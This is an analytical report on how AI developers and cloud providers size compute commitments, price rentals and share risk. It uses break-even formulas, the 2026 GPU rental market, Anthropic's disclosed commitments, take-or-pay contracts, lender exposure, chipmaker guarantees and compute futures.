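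Most of the largest contracts are missing from the public figures. SemiAnalysis reports that customers rent mostly through privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Semafor notes that two of the main price-data firms, Ornn and Silicon Data, cannot see the biggest companies' contracts and rely on spot prices at smaller neoclouds, which fluctuate more. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy introduced daily prices for four Nvidia chips, but these cover publicly available on-demand and interruptible services. A developer negotiating for 20,000 chips will learn more about *r* from the offers it receives than from any of these sources.

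### How much to commit when demand is uncertain

The break-even rule works for a single chip whose utilisation the developer can predict. A developer choosing the size of a whole cluster knows only roughly how many chips it will need. If it commits to *K* chips, it pays *rK* an hour. When its demand, *D*, exceeds *K*, it rents the difference at *p*. Its expected cost per hour is:

*C*(*K*) = *rK* + *p* · E[max(*D* − *K*, 0)]

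The second term is the on-demand price multiplied by the average number of extra chips the developer has to rent. One more committed chip adds *r* to the first term. It saves *p* in the hours when demand would otherwise exceed the commitment, and the probability of this is P(*D* > *K*). The developer should keep adding chips until the saving only just covers the cost:

P(*D* > *K*) = *r*/*p*

This applies the break-even rule to the last chip in the cluster. At the October rates, the developer should commit to the number of chips that it expects its needs to exceed 78% of the time.

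Suppose a developer's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500 chips. Demand exceeds 724 chips about 78% of the time, so 724 is the best number to commit to, even though the developer needs 1,000 on average.

| Chips committed | Committed cost per hour | Average on-demand cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $3,530 | $3,530 |
| 724 | $1,984 | $1,063 | $3,047 |
| 1,000 | $2,740 | $441 | $3,181 |
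| 1,500 | $4,110 | $0 | $4,110 |

Committing to enough chips for the busiest hour costs more than committing to none. Committing to average demand costs only about 4% more than the cheapest option, so a moderate forecasting error adds little to the cost.

A larger discount justifies a larger commitment. Stokely and colleagues found that on-demand machines cost 2.1 times as much as those on three-year commitments. At that ratio, the developer in the example should commit to 1,024 chips, the level its demand exceeds 48% of the time. Stokely and colleagues use a similar method, but their printed cost function counts only on-demand use and idle commitments, leaving out the cost of committed machines in use. Taken literally, it would recommend a somewhat larger commitment than the formula above.

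Demand can complicate the calculation. In Snowflake's records, use of one group of machines grew by 58% a year over three years, but it fell from one week to the next 37% of the time. Demand was also about 8% lower over Christmas and New Year than in the two weeks before. New hardware can also reduce the number of machines a company needs. In four hardware changes, the median query time fell by 20% to 50%.

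Snowflake can add to a commitment but cannot normally reduce it. The company therefore calculates the best commitment level for every forecast period from one week to a year, and commits to the lowest result. It can add more the following week. Stokely and colleagues also recommend staggering the start dates so that some commitments are always about to expire and the buyer can shrink its total by not replacing them. In their example, perfect staggering saved about 1% over a four-week holiday period.

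At the best commitment level, about 4.3% of Snowflake's committed capacity would still be idle, mostly at weekends and on weeknights. A company survey found that about 5% of its work, including software tests and overnight builds, could wait for those hours. An AI developer could similarly run research jobs at night on chips that serve users during the day. Snowflake's forecasts would be harder to copy because they rest on several years of fairly regular business use.

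### When there are no chips to rent

The formula so far assumes that the developer can always rent more chips at the advertised price. If it cannot, it may have to delay a training run or turn users away. Let *q* be the probability that on-demand chips are missing when the developer needs them, and *L* the loss for each missing chip-hour. Each hour of demand above the commitment then costs, on average:

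(1 − *q*)*p* + *qL*

Suppose chips are unavailable half the time and each unavailable hour costs the developer $10, an invented figure. An uncovered hour then costs (0.5 × $3.53) + (0.5 × $10), or about $6.77. The threshold falls from 78% to 2.74 ÷ 6.77, or about 40%, so the developer should now commit to some chips that it expects to need less than half the time.

| Chance that on-demand chips are missing | Cost of an uncovered hour | Threshold | Best commitment |
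|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.53 | 78% | 724 chips |
| 50% | $6.77 | 40% | 1,095 chips |
| 80% | $8.71 | 31% | 1,185 chips |
| 100% | $10.00 | 27% | 1,226 chips |

A developer should commit to 371 more chips if its rental market goes from reliable to failing half the time, but only another 131 if the market then disappears completely.

The relevant probability is the chance of a shortage when the developer itself needs more chips. This may be much higher than the average over the year, since a popular new use of AI can fill every developer's machines at once. *L* is also difficult to estimate. The developer may lose little by delaying a research job until tomorrow, but a user who cannot get an answer may switch to a competitor.

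A shortage can also make itself worse. If buyers fear they will find nothing to rent, they reserve more chips or hold on to ones they are not using. This leaves fewer chips for everyone else and raises *q*, which gives other buyers a reason to do the same.

### Sharing spare capacity

How much spare capacity customers save by sharing a provider depends on how closely their demands move together. The spare capacity needed for a given level of reliability rises in proportion to the standard deviation of demand, a measure of how much it varies. If *n* equal buyers share a provider, and the correlation between any two buyers' demands is *ρ*, the provider needs this fraction of the spare capacity that they would hold separately:

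√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*]

A correlation of 0 means the buyers' demands are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together. For ten buyers with unrelated demands, the provider needs √0.1, or 32%, of the total spare capacity the buyers would hold separately. If each would have kept 100 spare chips, the provider needs about 316 instead of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.8, the fraction is √0.82, or 91%, and the provider needs about 906.

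Adding buyers doesn't solve this problem. With 100 buyers, the fraction falls to 10% if their demands are uncorrelated, but only to 90% if the correlation is 0.8.

Snowflake serves many businesses from the same groups of machines, and Stokely and colleagues report that sudden increases in different customers' use are usually unrelated. However, many customers schedule jobs at the start of the hour or at midnight. Other companies do the same, so cloud providers take longest to supply new machines when Snowflake needs them most.

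A provider can benefit when AI developers need capacity at different times. One may be training a model while another is between training runs, and users in Asia and America are busy at different hours. These differences help with daily peaks, but much less when demand for AI grows everywhere in the same quarter. A provider of outside testers has a similar problem if several developers are about to release models at the same time.

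### Carlton's model of likely and unlikely demand

Pooling seems to favour leaving all spare capacity to outside suppliers. Carlton (1979), in *Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty*, explained why buyers might still produce part of what they need. Wadeson (2017), in *Profit Maximising Rigid Prices and Vertical Integration*, describes the main assumptions of Carlton's model. Competing suppliers must decide how much to produce before they know demand. They throw away whatever they cannot sell, and the price does not adjust in the meantime.

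Under these assumptions, the price must be higher than the cost of production, because suppliers have to recover the cost of unsold units from the ones they sell. If a unit costs $2.00 to make and suppliers sell two-thirds of what they produce, they need to charge $3.00 to break even. A buyer that makes its own unit and uses it 95% of the time pays about $2.11 per use, which is less than the supplier's price. If it used the unit only 20% of the time, it would pay $10.00 per use. The buyer therefore saves money by making the units it expects to use more than 67% of the time (2.00 ÷ 3.00) and buying the rest from suppliers as needed. This threshold is *r*/*p* with the cost of production in place of the committed price.

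A chip-hour fits this description well, since nobody can store an unused one. A reservation can also provide much of what ownership provides in the model. Wadeson describes long contracts with priority in supply as "vertical quasi-integration", an arrangement close to common ownership. Carmakers have used both approaches. By the 1920s, shortages had led Ford to take over much of its own supply, while Toyota keeps close relationships with separate suppliers.

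In the model, once buyers have all covered their likely demand in-house, suppliers are left with customers who need them only occasionally. If suppliers in the example could sell only half their output, they would have to charge $4.00. That would lower the dividing line to 50%, and buyers would take still more production in-house. On-demand compute may be expensive partly for this reason. Rozek (1982), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Vertical Integration Under Uncertainty*, notes that it is unclear in Carlton's model whether integration benefits society. Integration may lead to more production or to fewer satisfied customers, although it can improve coordination between stages of production.

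Other models reach different conclusions about how much buyers will produce for themselves. In one by the economist Jerry Green, which Wadeson also describes, prices are fixed from outside and the only stable results are generally complete integration or none. Carlton's finding that buyers both make and buy depends partly on the assumption that each customer tries only one supplier in each period. If customers could quickly find another supplier with stock, they would have less reason to produce for themselves.

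Wadeson examines a supplier without competitors that sets one price and keeps it as demand changes. The supplier adds capacity until the probability that demand will reach that capacity equals the cost of a unit of capacity divided by what the unit earns in use, after running costs. Suppose a chip costs its owner $2.00 an hour whether or not it is used, plus $0.30 an hour when in use, and rents for $3.53 an hour. The ratio is 2.00 ÷ 3.23, or 62%. The supplier will choose a capacity that demand exceeds 62% of the time, so it will often be sold out even when it has planned correctly.

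When that happens, a fixed price does not direct scarce units to the customers who value them most. In Wadeson's simulations, the reason to integrate is strongest when the input requires a lot of capital, as compute does, and when the buyer can use it especially efficiently. The assumption of a single supplier does not fit neoclouds, but their costs also favour integration. McKinsey estimated that a neocloud's returns flatten if utilisation falls below 80%, which leaves little room to keep chips idle in case a customer appears.

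### The rental market in 2026

Chips for rent were scarce in early 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. On-demand chips of every type were sold out. When the firm looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none available. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

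Buyers mostly acted in line with the scarcity calculation. Customers with on-demand chips kept them despite higher prices. Smaller AI developers had typically signed contracts for one to three years, but they increasingly wanted more than four years and agreed to pay over 20% in advance. The largest developers, which already dominated four- and five-year contracts, added shorter contracts and renewed those for their older clusters.

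Buyers may have committed early to avoid rising prices as well as shortages. A buyer who signed at $1.70 an hour in October paid $0.65 an hour less than one who signed in March, saving about $5,700 per chip over the year. Buyers who expected prices to keep rising had good reason to commit early even if they thought they could always find chips. The rental data cannot separate the two motives, although a customer who keeps an idle on-demand chip is probably worried about finding another.

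Prices kept rising after March. Semafor reported that by May, the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, had doubled since February. Ornn's price for the older H100 had risen 63% in a month. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A product that received both increases became 37.5% more expensive. Supply was also growing quickly. CoreWeave (2026) reported that it had doubled its active power since the start of the year.

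This only partly fits Carlton's assumption of a fixed price. On-demand prices adjusted too slowly to prevent the shortage, but providers raised them a lot within a few months. Customers also contacted many suppliers, which customers in his model don't do, but searching helped little because so many suppliers had nothing to offer.

Chips several years old also became more expensive to rent. According to Gulf News (2026), CoreWeave said that rental prices for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, which include the A100 and H100, rose by 30% to 50% from the second quarter to the third. Developers could evidently still use older chips for much of their work and were willing to pay for them when newer ones were scarce. This is strong evidence that new generations of chips don't always make older ones cheap, at least during a shortage.

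In November, CoreWeave's chief executive said that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back. Gulf News gives no reason, but under the break-even rule, short rentals may earn more than a long contract. A provider can accept *r* for every hour of a long contract, or keep the chip for short rentals and earn *p* whenever it is busy. With *r* at $2.74 and *p* at $3.53, short rentals earn more if the chip is busy over 78% of the time. A provider that expects prices to rise may also hold back capacity to avoid locking in today's rate. A shortage can therefore make providers reluctant to sign long contracts even as it leads buyers to seek them.

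Later that month, the market weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, a summary of the report, an executive at a company that runs AI models for others said multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Another company's chief executive had just agreed three- to five-year leases on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to pass on to others capacity they had already reserved.

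A change in availability alone could produce some of this selling. In the earlier example, a developer commits to 1,095 chips when it expects rentals to fail half the time. If it becomes confident that it can always rent chips, it wants only 724 and tries to sell the other 371, even though its demand hasn't changed. But newly delivered servers and weaker demand would have similar effects, and one trading event is a small and self-selected sample.

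The evidence for a general fall in prices is mixed. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, but the implied price that EconoTimes reported rose 4.7% in the week to November 28. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week, while the B300's fell 5.7%. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for B300 chips and GB300 systems fell 10% in November. This was the first monthly fall for many of these contracts, according to International Business Times' *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

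Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and rents them from others, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little, but rising significantly for large blocks with fast connections. He gave no figures for these price changes. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which is consistent with the first half of his account. At the same time, Musk was looking for GB300 systems to run the company's Grok chatbot, so that it could use more of its own supercomputer for training. He wanted only systems that were already running.

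In Carlton's model, a buyer can add identical units one at a time. A developer cannot assemble a training cluster from a few hundred spare chips at each of fifty providers, because the chips have to exchange data quickly. The long contracts that SemiAnalysis describes cover clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more, and the developers help choose the networking and storage. A developer may have to own or reserve such a cluster even if it expects utilisation below the break-even point, because no on-demand market offers a substitute. The formulas are more useful for serving users and running small experiments, where a developer can add or give up chips in small numbers.

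## Who pays when reserved compute stands idle

Under most large contracts, a developer that reserves a large cluster and later needs only half the chips must still pay the full bill. Such a contract is called a commitment, because the buyer must pay even if its needs change. It may cover chips, buildings or electricity, and the buyer need not own any of them.

Renting compute does not make its cost variable. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had committed to about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

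Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute cost in a given quarter hardly depends on that quarter's sales. This helped while sales were growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If sales fell, Anthropic would still have to pay nearly the same amount for compute. At half the revenue, each dollar of compute would bring in $1.04, leaving almost nothing for staff and other expenses.

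Some of Anthropic's compute is closer to a variable cost. When demand exceeded its reserved capacity in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost much more than its long contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). That was about half of its compute expense for the quarter. The purchase was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, but Anthropic could cut this spending fairly quickly if demand fell.

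### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Most developers keep their compute contracts private, but Anthropic had to describe its own in the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It filed the prospectus on October 26 and amended it twice in November.

An earlier, confidential version gave a total of at least $518 billion over about a decade, of which about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Four commitments totalling $413.7 billion account for that share: at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and about $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. Most of the rest was an agreement with xAI that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice.

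Anthropic's prospectus describes the shortfall clause in its Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has similar terms. By November, the minimum spend with Google had risen to $121.3 billion for the period from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services in that period, it would owe another $21.3 billion for services it had not used. It can leave either contract only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

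News reports in the autumn gave several different totals for Anthropic's commitments, because they counted different things.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | June 30 | Fixed or minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| $321.4 billion | June 30 | Leases signed but not yet started |
| At least $518 billion | Reported September 29 | Expected spending with six partners, including cancellable contracts |
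| Up to $807 billion | October 26 | A press estimate that mixes minimums, upper limits and forecasts |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All signed purchase and lease agreements, running to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | An update of the November 2 total |

Anthropic's own measures overlap, so adding them would count some payments twice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate as a measure of fixed liabilities. The increase from $518 billion to $895.4 billion in five weeks therefore does not mean that Anthropic signed $377 billion of new contracts, although it did sign some. Its minimum with Microsoft, for instance, rose to $44.9 billion.

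Some of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments may never fall due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion is in agreements that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, is firmer. But the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under agreements with no fixed amount. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that Anthropic left its table of obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing.

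### What a revenue shortfall would do

Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. If sales stayed at that rate, its annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, $2 billion less than the commitments due that year.

Anthropic's operating costs other than compute were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, estimated from figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme. Without that charge, these costs were running at about $22.7 billion a year. The table assumes that they stay at this level and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments.

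| Revenue over the year | Amount | Left after commitments | Left after other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% above the third-quarter pace | $101.8 billion | $32.0 billion | $9.3 billion |
| At the third-quarter pace | $67.8 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$24.7 billion |
| 25% below the third-quarter pace | $50.9 billion | −$18.9 billion | −$41.6 billion |

Anthropic would need $92.5 billion in revenue over the year to break even. Growth of about 13% a quarter would be enough, and its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. It could also survive a bad year. The company expected to have $213 billion in cash and investments after its share offering, according to newmoney's *Anthropic*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. If revenue fell 25%, the company would use up about a fifth of that.

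The later years are riskier. Anthropic has promised $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year's $69.8 billion, $377.7 billion remains over three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter pace, the company would be about $256 billion short by the end of 2030, which is more than the cash it expected to have. It would have to raise more money or renegotiate. Revenue needs to roughly double from its third-quarter pace and stay there, even if no other cost rises.

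These cash payments may not match the expenses in Anthropic's accounts for the same year. Some may fall due before the buildings they pay for are running. Anthropic's prospectus describes this as a liquidity risk, because a delayed building earns nothing while other bills still have to be paid.

A revenue shortfall would also make borrowing more expensive. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes, which Anthropic can issue to cover its quarterly lease payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune article, adds that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. With annual compounding, $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.4 billion over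 five years at 9%, and to $18.4 billion at 13%. After a missed condition, the holder may also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $11.8 billion of shares for $10 billion of debt at the expense of existing shareholders.

Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that some defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay them.

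Anthropic has a reason to take these risks. It says it has underestimated its compute needs before and that customers regularly want more than it can supply. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "cone of uncertainty" in forecasting these needs, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Under the earlier formula for choosing a commitment, a developer reserves more chips when a shortage would be costly. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that the developer cannot afford the idle chips. At this scale, a large enough error could threaten the company's survival, which is a reason to commit to less than the formula gives.

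### Take-or-pay in natural gas

Natural gas producers used take-or-pay contracts long before cloud companies did. Once a producer has drilled wells and connected them to a pipeline company's network, it may have no other convenient buyer. A take-or-pay clause therefore requires the pipeline company to take or pay for a minimum share of the contracted gas.

Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts*, argued that such a clause does more than protect the producer. It can also lead the buyer to take gas only when the gas is worth more to it than to anyone else. Suppose the contract price is *p* and the producer could sell unwanted gas elsewhere for *s*. If the buyer must pay a fraction *δ* of the price for gas it leaves, taking a unit costs it only *p* − *δp* more than refusing it. This extra cost equals *s* when:

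*δ* = 1 − *s*/*p*

The buyer then refuses the gas exactly when someone else would value it more. A producer with good alternative customers needs only a small payment for refused gas, while one with no other customers needs the full price.

For compute, *s* is the rent that a provider could get from another customer. The October 2026 price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour. If the next customer would pay 30% less, or $1.92, the formula gives a payment of $0.82 for each unused hour. If the contract instead charges the full $2.74 for unused hours too, the developer has no reason to release the chips. It will run even trivial jobs on them because an extra hour costs it nothing, even though another company would pay $1.92 for that hour.

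The developer can avoid wasting reserved chips if the contract lets it rent them to someone else. Some AI companies were trying to transfer reserved capacity to others in November 2026. Without the right to do so, full take-or-pay is hard to justify as a way to direct chips to their best use during a shortage, when the provider could easily replace the developer. Its main purpose is probably to satisfy lenders, who want the provider to have a fixed income that does not depend on finding another customer.

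Gas and compute also differ in whether the unused part can be used later. Gas that a pipeline company did not take usually stayed in the ground, and many contracts let the buyer collect it later without paying again. An unused chip-hour cannot be saved, so a provider can offer extra hours later only by giving up hours that it could have sold to someone else.

A take-or-pay clause can protect a supplier well when one buyer has a bad year, but it is much weaker when most buyers are in trouble at once, as happened in the American gas industry. After the shortages of the 1970s, pipeline companies signed contracts with high minimum payments. Masten and Crocker argued that federal limits on gas prices had pushed these minimums up, because buyers who could not offer more money offered firmer commitments instead. When demand fell in the early 1980s, the pipeline companies owed billions of dollars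 for gas they could not sell. Many refused to pay in full, and producers generally settled for a fraction of what the contracts promised. Federal regulators later allowed the pipeline companies to recover part of the cost from their customers.

### How losses pass from developer to lender

Neoclouds borrow against their customers' contracts. Typically, a separate company owns the chips and holds the customer contract, and its lenders have first claim on both. In October 2026, for example, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

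An example with invented figures shows who loses at each stage. A neocloud buys a cluster for $10 billion, borrowing $8 billion at 9% and raising $2 billion from its owners. A developer agrees to pay $3 billion a year for five years. Each year, running the cluster costs $0.5 billion and repaying the loans with interest costs about $2.06 billion, which leaves $0.44 billion for the owners.

If demand for its models falls and the developer uses only 60% of the chips, it still pays the full $3 billion. The developer alone bears the loss of $1.2 billion a year on idle chips.

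If the developer fails after two years and the neocloud can rent out the chips only at 40% less, its annual income falls to $1.8 billion. That leaves $1.3 billion a year after running costs, well below the loan payments. The neocloud still owes $5.2 billion, but three more years of this reduced income are worth only about $3.3 billion when discounted at the same 9% rate, so the lenders lose $1.9 billion. The owners have received about $0.9 billion of their $2 billion and lose the rest.

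Advance payment changes who bears losses first. Smaller developers were paying over 20% in advance in early 2026. On this contract, that would be $3 billion, which the neocloud would not have to borrow. But if the neocloud failed before delivering the chips, the developer might recover little of that money, because the lenders have the first claim on the chips.

Landlords and power companies may be exposed for longer than the lenders. Anthropic's Broadcom leases last five years, while some of its power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years. Global Data Center Hub points out that lenders can fall back on the chips, whereas the owner of a gas plant built for one customer's data centres has no similar fallback. Judged by asset specificity, the plant is often the riskier investment.

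A neocloud may have little financial slack, as CoreWeave's accounts show. At the end of the third quarter of 2026, it had a backlog of $132.5 billion in revenue that customers had promised but it had not yet earned. Its net interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million, leaving a loss of $639 million before tax and other items.

The backlog is nearly four times CoreWeave's debt, which was roughly $35 billion according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the company still has to buy chips and electricity to earn much of the backlog. Its operating income is what remains after depreciation, which is not a cash payment in that quarter, so CoreWeave had more than $207 million in cash available for interest. If it had to refinance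 all its debt at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay about $350 million more a year in interest.

Investors seem to regard the company as risky despite its contracts. The analyst Nick Patience wrote in November that its unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%. Holders of these bonds have no direct claim on particular chips or customer payments, so the yield reflects a higher risk than that faced by lenders whose loans are backed by a contract.

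### Guarantees from chipmakers

A chipmaker can take on some of the risk so that its customers can borrow and buy more chips. Nvidia does this in several ways, and the amounts are easy to confuse.

Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold compute through April 2032, under an arrangement that began with a $6.3 billion order. It works like insurance for CoreWeave, because Nvidia takes on part of the cost of leaving chips idle when no other customer rents them.

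Nvidia had $32 billion of conditional commitments to neoclouds at the end of its October quarter, down from $36 billion a quarter earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The commitments take effect only if the neocloud finds its own finance and gets the capacity running, and Nvidia accepts it. A delay can reduce or cancel them. "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore," Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said of neoclouds that miss their deadlines. The commitments therefore protect lenders if a neocloud lacks customers, but not if it finishes building late.

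Nvidia has given guarantees with a maximum exposure of $118 billion. Of this, $105 billion, or 89%, is for a single campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Another $9.5 billion supports credit for power and systems, and $3.5 billion covers neoclouds' obligations for land, power and buildings.

According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), the Ohio guarantee takes effect for each of nine buildings as that building is finished, with the first expected in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia's exposure rises to at most $105 billion and then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has not yet had to pay anything under its guarantees, but this is weak evidence about the risk, since the largest guarantee has not started and demand for compute has been strong.

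Broadcom's guarantee on the $63 billion Anthropic lease, by contrast, covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price if Anthropic stops paying. In the earlier example, the lenders were owed $5.2 billion on chips worth $3.3 billion. A guarantor on the same terms would owe them about $0.5 billion, the difference between $3.8 billion (72.5% of the debt) and $3.3 billion, and their loss would fall from $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion. The lenders bear losses of up to 27.5% of the outstanding amount, so they still have reason to check whether Anthropic can pay.

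Both companies' guarantees are most likely to be needed when the chipmaker itself is in trouble. If demand for AI falls sharply, Nvidia will sell fewer chips just as its partners begin to default. It has also promised about $390 billion to its own suppliers, largely for memory and other components. Part of the cost of idle compute could therefore pass from a developer to a neocloud and then to Nvidia, which would also be paying for parts it no longer needed.

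### Do these contracts make lending safer?

There is a good case that take-or-pay contracts make lending to neoclouds safer. A lender financing a data centre without customers has to guess how many people will want compute and what they will pay. With a take-or-pay contract, it mainly has to judge whether one company will pay its bills. If that company is Microsoft or Meta, which have large profits from other businesses, the risk is fairly small. Matching a five-year loan to a five-year contract also reduces the risk that the chips will be obsolete before the neocloud repays the loan. Even after a default, the lenders can rent out the chips again, and in 2026 rents for chips several years old were rising.

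A contract can also help finance a site that neither the developer nor the neocloud could afford alone. A young developer may have little credit history and a neocloud may have little money, but the developer's promise to pay, together with a chipmaker's guarantee, can persuade a bank to lend.

The opposing argument is that many apparently separate loans depend on a few companies. Suppose a lender finances five neoclouds, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is about 0.00003%. If all five depend on the same developer and fail only when it does, the chance is 5%. The lender's average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, any loss hits all five loans at once. Nscale and Lambda, for example, both have very large contracts with Anthropic. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the bank Rothschild, described a "concentrated bet"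 on two companies earning enough to support all this financing.

The chips are also worth least when the lender needs to sell them. If a large developer fails because demand has fallen, its chips will come onto the rental market while other developers are trying to get rid of theirs. If rents fell by 70%, instead of the 40% assumed in the example above, annual income after running costs would be only $0.4 billion, and the lenders' loss would rise from $1.9 billion to about $4.2 billion of the $5.2 billion they were owed. Specialised chips could lose even more value. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers the Google-designed chips in the Broadcom deal harder to rent out again than Nvidia's, because fewer companies use them.

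Guarantees do not remove this risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that they may protect individual lenders while concentrating losses elsewhere in the financial system. Gas producers' experience supports his argument, since their contracts also looked safest when considered individually.

Contracts can also fail on the supplier's side. According to Patience, Lambda missed a deadline for securing a site, which allowed Anthropic to terminate $34.9 billion of its contract, and Nscale had not yet found financing for its own contract. A neocloud needs the developer's promise in order to borrow, but that promise may be conditional on the loan. Such a contract gives the lender less protection than its headline value suggests and the developer less certainty of getting chips.

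Take-or-pay contracts make a single loan safer when the customer has other sources of income and the chips suit many users. They do much less to protect lenders as a group against a general fall in demand for AI. A lender can therefore learn more by adding up its exposure to each developer, across all the neoclouds and data centres it finances, than by judging each contract separately.

### Moving price risk with compute futures

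A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Compute futures would normally settle in cash against an agreed index of market prices. If the index is below the fixed price on the final date, the buyer of the contract pays the seller the difference, and if it is above, the seller pays the buyer.

Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s whose rental contract ends next spring. It sells futures covering one month, or 730,000 chip-hours, at $2.74 per chip-hour. If rents fall by 30% to $1.92, it earns $1.4 million from its chips instead of $2.0 million, but the futures make up the $0.6 million difference. A developer worried about rising prices could buy the futures. Banks might then lend to the neocloud more readily, because its income would depend less on market rents.

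Futures protect against a change in price but not against idle chips. If rents fell to $1.92 and half the chips also stood idle, the neocloud would earn $0.7 million from rent and $0.6 million from the futures, well short of $2.0 million. Futures would also do little for a developer that loses its customers to a competitor, because its reserved chips would stand idle while the market price stayed the same.

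Compute is harder to hedge than oil or metal because nobody can store it. A trader can buy copper now, store it and deliver it later, which keeps the futures price from rising much above today's price plus interest and storage. No trader can buy chip-hours in December and deliver them in June, so the June futures price depends on expected supply and demand. A dealer who sells June futures cannot hold stock to cover the risk and may charge more for taking it. Electricity is also difficult to store, yet companies trade electricity futures widely, which suggests that the lack of storage makes hedging more expensive but not impossible.

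The index must also follow the prices that the company actually faces. If changes in the index and in the company's own rents have a correlation of *ρ*, the best possible hedge leaves this fraction of the original variation, measured by its standard deviation:

√(1 − *ρ*²)

The hedge leaves 60% of the variation when the correlation is 0.8 and 31% when it is 0.95. Compute indices may not reach 0.95, because prices for small and large clusters seemed to move so differently in late November 2026. A company with a five-year contract for 20,000 connected chips would get limited protection from an index of single-chip rentals.

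Hedging can also create cash problems. Exchanges require traders to cover losses as prices move, before the contract ends. If the neocloud had sold $2.0 million of futures and their price had then risen 63%, as Ornn's H100 price did in the spring of 2026, it would have owed about $1.3 million immediately. It would have earned the matching gain only later, when it rented out its chips. A company with a lot of debt might not have enough cash to cover the loss until then.

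The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates compute futures in the United States. An exchange can ask the Commission to approve a new contract, which starts a 45-day review that the Commission can extend. The exchange can instead certify that the contract complies with the law and usually start trading it the next business day, although certification does not mean that the Commission has endorsed the contract.

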